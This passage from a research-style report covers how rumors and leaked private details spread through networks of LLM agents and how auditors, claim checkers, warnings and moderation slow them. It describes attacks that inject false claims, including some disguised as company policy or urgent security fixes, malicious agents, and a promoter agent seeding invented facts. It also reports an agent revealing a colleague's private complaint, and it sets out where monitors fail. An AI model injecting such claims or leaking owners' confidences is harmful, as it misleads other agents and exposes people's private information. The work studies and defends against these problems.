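| Task-Graph Contextual Integrity | The task plan, and all agents' memory and messages | Doesn't work |
| GAAP | The agent's own tools and data | Works, with the problem of broad labels |

None of these experiments took place on a live forum, so "works" here means only that the owner can set up the measure without anyone else's cooperation. An owner could adapt RECONS by checking whether the whole public may see each value. The forum's operator could also filter posts, but it wouldn't know what each owner allows, so it could only remove whatever looks private. That amounts to blanket redaction, and a detector tends to miss facts like Ruth's appointment.

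None of these measures gives an owner control over the next agent. This was a problem even among colleagues in the office simulation. With the medium instruction, Alice's or Carol's agent directly revealed the problem with Bob in 32 runs. In 19 of those, Bob's agent told him plainly in its final report that a colleague didn't want to work with him, and in another 10 it hinted at this. Alice's instruction didn't apply to Bob's agent, which was doing its job by keeping Bob informed.

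The same would happen on a forum even if every owner used GAAP. When the second agent reads the post about Ruth, its copy of GAAP would label the text as coming from the forum, not as something Ruth wanted kept private. Its owner would have no obvious reason to stop it repeating a public post. Protecting Ruth at that point would require her terms to stay attached to the text and strangers' software to follow them.

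## Measures that slow or correct a rumor

Unlike a leak, a rumor needs agents to go on believing and repeating it, so measures against rumors can still help after the first post. The containment formula of Niu and colleagues shows where they can act if we split the exposures over each link into a daily rate and a number of days:

R = k × c × T × a

The number of new spreaders per early spreader is R = k × c × T × a, where k is the number of contacts, c is how often each contact meets the claim per day, T is how many days an agent repeats it, and a is the chance that an exposed agent adopts it. With ten contacts, one exposure per contact every ten days, four days of repetition and a 50% chance of adoption, R = 10 × 0.1 × 4 × 0.5 = 2. Halving any one of these numbers lowers R to the threshold of 1. Cutting contacts, repetition and adoption by 21% each has about the same effect.

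### Fewer contacts: why hubs come first

Suppose an operator can make some agents immune, for example by verifying everything they receive and send. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Immunization of complex networks*, calculated how many nodes need this protection if the operator picks them at random. The necessary share is:

g = 1 − (1/λ) × ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩

λ is the rate at which a spreader passes the claim to each contact, divided by the rate at which it stops spreading. ⟨k⟩ is the average number of contacts and ⟨k²⟩ the average of their squares.

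In the earlier example, 990 agents have five contacts each and ten hubs have 205, so the threshold ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩ is about 0.016. If λ is 0.1, random protection has to cover about 843 of the 1,000 agents to stop the rumor. Protecting just the ten hubs also stops it, because no remaining agent has more than five unprotected contacts, which puts the threshold at 5/25 = 0.2 or higher, above λ. Ten agents picked at random would include a hub only about one time in ten.

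*Epidemics on social networks* (2013) describes acquaintance immunization, a way to find hubs without a map of the network. It picks nodes at random and protects one random contact of each. In the example, 29% of all links lead to a hub, so the chosen contact is a hub 29% of the time, compared with 1% for a node picked at random.

However, the hubs have to be almost completely protected. *Epidemic spreading with immunization rate on complex networks* (2011) concludes that protecting hubs in scale-free networks fails unless every protected hub is fully immune. The ten hubs in the example don't need full immunity, but a verifier that stopped half of the adoptions at those hubs would raise the threshold only from 0.016 to 0.030. It would have to stop about 89% of them to contain this rumor.

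An operator could instead limit how much each agent sends. *Behaviors of susceptible-infected epidemics on scale-free networks with identical infectivity* compares ordinary spread with spread in which every node can make the same number of contacts per step. Protecting hubs helped much less under this limit, presumably because it had already removed most of their advantage as spreaders. A sending limit also reduced the effect of extra contacts in Niu and colleagues' simulations of 32 agents. When every link carried the same traffic, the chance of a large outbreak rose from 27% with 16 contacts per agent to 58% with 30. When each sender had a fixed total to divide among its contacts, the chance stayed between 16% and 28% at every density.

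On a forum, one post reaches every reader in full, so the operator would have to cap the number of feeds that show each post instead of the number of posts.

### Have researchers tested this on agents?

Some measures have slowed or corrected rumors in small teams. In *MAS-Shield*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) connected six agents, one of them malicious, and had other models audit 30% of the agents. The audited agents were either chosen at random or the most central, based on their number of links, position on the paths between other agents, and closeness to all the others. The table shows accuracy on common-sense questions under a mixture of attacks, including false information.

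| Team layout | No auditing | Random agents | Most central agents | All agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 68.7% | 85.7% | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Tree | 65.3% | 86.4% | 89.3% | 90.2% |
| Chain | 67.9% | 87.7% | 90.6% | 91.0% |
| Cycle | 65.4% | 87.2% | 87.6% | 87.4% |
| Fully connected | 68.8% | 90.1% | 90.1% | 90.4% |

As the theory predicts, auditing central agents helped most in the star network and made almost no difference in networks where all positions are alike. The advantage over random auditing is modest, but with only six agents, a random choice of two includes the center a third of the time. In a large network, a random audit would miss most of the hubs.

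The evidence from larger networks comes from simulated attacks on an established convention. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated 10,000 agents that tried to agree on one of two words. To save money, they replaced live models with tables of the choices that four language models make in each situation. Once the population had settled on a word, they added agents that always used the other one. In the most unequal network, the median share of these agents needed to overturn the convention was 3% when they were placed at the hubs, 16% at random positions and 35% at the least connected positions.

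This suggests that hubs are also a good place to start a correction, since in this game it makes no difference which word is "true". The same feature weakens the comparison, because agents judging a factual claim may have evidence to consider and no reward for matching their neighbors. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) used false statements and found that they spread faster and further from central agents, while those from agents at the edge often did not spread. Nobody seems to have protected or rate-limited the hubs of a large agent network and then measured how far an ordinary rumor spread.

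### Less adoption: checking claims against their history

Xie and colleagues designed a countermeasure for task teams that mainly lowers the chance that an agent adopts a claim it receives. It intercepts every message and uses a language model to split the message into single claims. A smaller model then compares each claim with a "lineage graph", a record of earlier claims, their sources, and which ones support or contradict one another.

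Suppose the record contains the confirmed fact that a project uses version 1 of a software library. The system delivers a message that repeats this. If an agent writes that the project uses version 2, the system returns the message with the contrary evidence and an instruction to rewrite it. After a set number of failed attempts, the system removes the claim and delivers the rest of the message.

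A claim is uncertain if it neither follows from the confirmed record nor contradicts it, such as a claim that the library has moved to a new website. In Speed mode, the system passes uncertain claims on with a warning label and keeps them out of the record. In Strict mode, it checks all of them against a knowledge base. In Balanced mode, it checks only those from hubs, such as agents that summarise other agents' work or make decisions.

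Xie and colleagues tested the system in three frameworks: a chain, a hub-based team and a fully connected team. They inserted one false claim, either stated plainly or presented as company policy or an urgent security fix. In the table, AGrail is an existing guardrail that checks whole messages, and the control-flow guard checks whether one agent may hand work to another.

| Measure | Result free of the false claim | Free of it and usable | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
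|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |

(Tokens are the units of text that a language model processes, and they largely determine what it costs to run.)

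These averages make the defenses look somewhat better than they are, because the plain claims rarely got through even without protection. For the two disguised versions, about 2% of unprotected runs ended free of the claim. Self-review raised this to 6%, Speed to 86%, Balanced to 90% and Strict to 93%. AGrail and the control-flow guard often kept the false claim out by stopping the team from producing anything usable.

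Balanced mode did almost as well as Strict mode with about half the tokens, which supports concentrating checks on hubs. The evidence is incomplete because no team checked an equal number of claims from randomly chosen agents. In the hub-based framework, each of the three modes stopped the fake security fix in 76.7% of runs, so more checking didn't help there.

Blocking was essential. When the researchers kept the checks but removed the steps that hold back or return a claim, only 3% of runs ended free of the false claim, even though these runs used more tokens than the other reduced versions. The checks also need a source to compare claims with, and Xie and colleagues built their own knowledge base for the tests. No such source could confirm where Ruth will be on Tuesday, so a rumor about her would probably be labeled and passed on.

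### Warnings before agents accept a claim

Yu and colleagues tried two simpler preventive measures on their simulated web of invented products and facts. Without any countermeasure, Qwen3-8B accepted 84.4% of the claims. Reminding it to judge independently and assess other sources lowered this to 79.7%. Marking the genuine web pages as official lowered it only to 83.4%. This small effect is unsurprising because the genuine pages never mentioned the invented item, so they gave agents no reason to reject it.

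Preventing honest agents from publishing any articles hardly helped either. They still accepted 83.1% of the claims, because the promoter's own articles stayed in the search results. Letting honest agents publish their doubts as well as their agreement lowered acceptance to 80.4%. A measure that stops agents from repeating a claim may therefore do little if everyone can still find the original.

### Correcting agents that already believe it

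Yu and colleagues also tested corrections after the promoter had gone silent. They either added one article disputing the claim to the simulated web or sent every honest agent a platform notice saying that the claim was false and shouldn't be shared as fact. By round 10, acceptance was 84.4% without a correction, 57.1% with the article and 27.8% with the notice.

By the time the article appeared, the promoter had written five articles, and the five honest agents could have added up to 25 more. Each search returned only three results, so agents could miss the article, whereas the notice reached everyone.

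But the two corrections differed in content as well as reach. The article argued that the evidence for the claim was inadequate, while the notice declared the claim false on the platform's authority and gave an instruction. Some agents may simply have obeyed. Sending a notice that wrongly declares a true claim false would show how much of the effect comes from obedience, and whether an attacker who could imitate the platform would be just as persuasive.

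Even the notice left more than a quarter of agents believing the claim. A correction can fail because it reaches only one of the places where the claim is stored. In this experiment, each agent rewrote its whole private memory every round and could replace the false claim then. An OpenClaw agent's long-term notes, however, stay in a file until something changes them. If the agent saves "install version 2" on Monday and reads a correction on Wednesday but doesn't save it, the correction is lost when the session resets, and on Thursday the agent loads Monday's note again. Adding a second note may not be enough, because the agent could later retrieve only the first, so deleting or amending the original is safer.

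Niu and colleagues' model shows how much forgetting a correction can cost. If agents that don't hold the claim receive and accept a correction at a rate v, and lose it again at a rate ω, the share that remains open to the claim is:

s = ω / (v + ω)

Suppose v is 0.1 per day. If corrections last only as long as a session and ω is 0.3, 75% of agents are open to the claim at any time, and a rumor whose R would otherwise be 2 still spreads, with an R of 1.5. If agents save the correction and ω falls to 0.01, the share is 9% and the rumor's R is 0.18, so it dies out quickly.

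Acting early also matters, because agents build further work on a claim once they accept it. In one framework, Xie and colleagues found that 1.0 rounds of contaminated work had accumulated before a correction at step 2, and 3.9 rounds before a correction at step 6. These counts show that later corrections leave more work to fix, but not that they are less persuasive.

### Moderating a simulated platform

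*MOSAIC* (Liu, Le and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways to moderate news across a whole platform, along with no moderation. The simulation started with 50 agents with human personas on a scale-free network and added up to two more at each of 40 steps. About one post in ten was a known false story. In the first setting, agents could attach community notes to posts and rate one another's notes. In the second, a separate language model reviewed posts, starting with the most popular, and removed those it was at least 90% confident were false. The third combined the two.

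Liu and colleagues conclude that all three kinds of moderation suppressed misinformation and increased engagement with true stories. Their counts support the claim about true stories better than the claim about misinformation. The table shows the number of likes, shares and comments on false posts and, in brackets, the proportion of all engagement they represent. For GPT-4o, the separate checker had no web access and reviewed five posts per step.

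| Model behind the agents | No moderation | Community notes | Separate checker | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 149 (2.3%) | 125 (1.3%) | 736 (4.8%) | 395 (2.9%) |
| GPT-4o | 12 (3.4%) | 35 (3.0%) | 374 (5.1%) | 249 (3.4%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38 (3.3%) | 0 (0%) | 349 (2.5%) | 12 (0.1%) |

With the separate checker, engagement with false posts rose for all three models, and false posts' share of all engagement rose for two of them. Community notes reduced that share for all three. Agents were generally much more active under moderation, perhaps because without it they had avoided posts they were unsure about. A platform could therefore report a growing lead for true stories while more of its users engaged with false ones.

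These agents stood in for people, which limits what the experiment shows about either people or AI agents. Liu and colleagues compared 204 people with agents built from their survey answers and found no statistically significant difference in likes or comments. But people gave an average of 5.7 likes per post and the agents gave 3.6, so the result is weak evidence that they behave alike. False news often outperforms true news among people, but it didn't in the simulation. The simulated agents also differ from those on Moltbook, which aren't instructed to act like a person of a particular age with particular interests.

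### Why a correction can't recall a secret

A correction changes what agents believe, so it can succeed even if the false text stays online. It can't make agents forget a secret, and it may expose the secret to more of them. Yu and colleagues' notice quoted the claim it corrected. A similar notice asking agents not to repeat that Ruth has an oncology appointment would reveal the appointment to every agent that had missed the original post.

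Claims that combine a rumor with leaked private information are especially hard to correct. If agents spread a rumor that Ruth has cancer when she only went for a routine check, an accurate correction would reveal part of her medical history.

### When the rumor is true

Some rumors are true, so every measure that suppresses rumors will sometimes suppress the truth. With GPT-4o, only 22% of the posts that the separate checker judged false without web access were actually false. Web access hardly improved this share. Reviewing ten posts per step instead of five, also with web access, raised it to 51%, and combining the checker with community notes raised it to 74%.

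When most claims are true, a filter with even a small false-alarm rate can block more true claims than false ones. Suppose agents make 10,000 claims, 200 of them false, and a filter catches 90% of the false ones. If it also flags 3% of the true ones, it blocks 180 false claims and 294 true ones. If it flags 12% of the true ones, it blocks 1,176 of them. Both false-alarm rates are realistic for small teams. When Wang and colleagues ran their auditors without an attack, a quick first check wrongly flagged 11% to 13% of cases, and a second review by stronger models reduced this to 2% to 3%.

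True claims are most likely to be blocked when they are unusual. A real change of supplier contradicts the confirmed record just as a false one does, and a real emergency patch looks much like the fake security fix that Xie and colleagues planted. Their tests measured whether teams avoided a false claim and finished the task, but not whether a surprising true report got through. Blocking a real security warning could easily be worse than letting several harmless rumors pass.

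False alarms do the most damage at hubs, where protection also helps most. *BlindGuard* (2025) describes a detector that flagged the harmless central agent of a star-shaped team and cut its outgoing links. The outer agents had no links to one another, so none of them could pass information to the rest. A warning label would have done less harm there, but in Xie and colleagues' tests, detection without blocking hardly stopped false claims.
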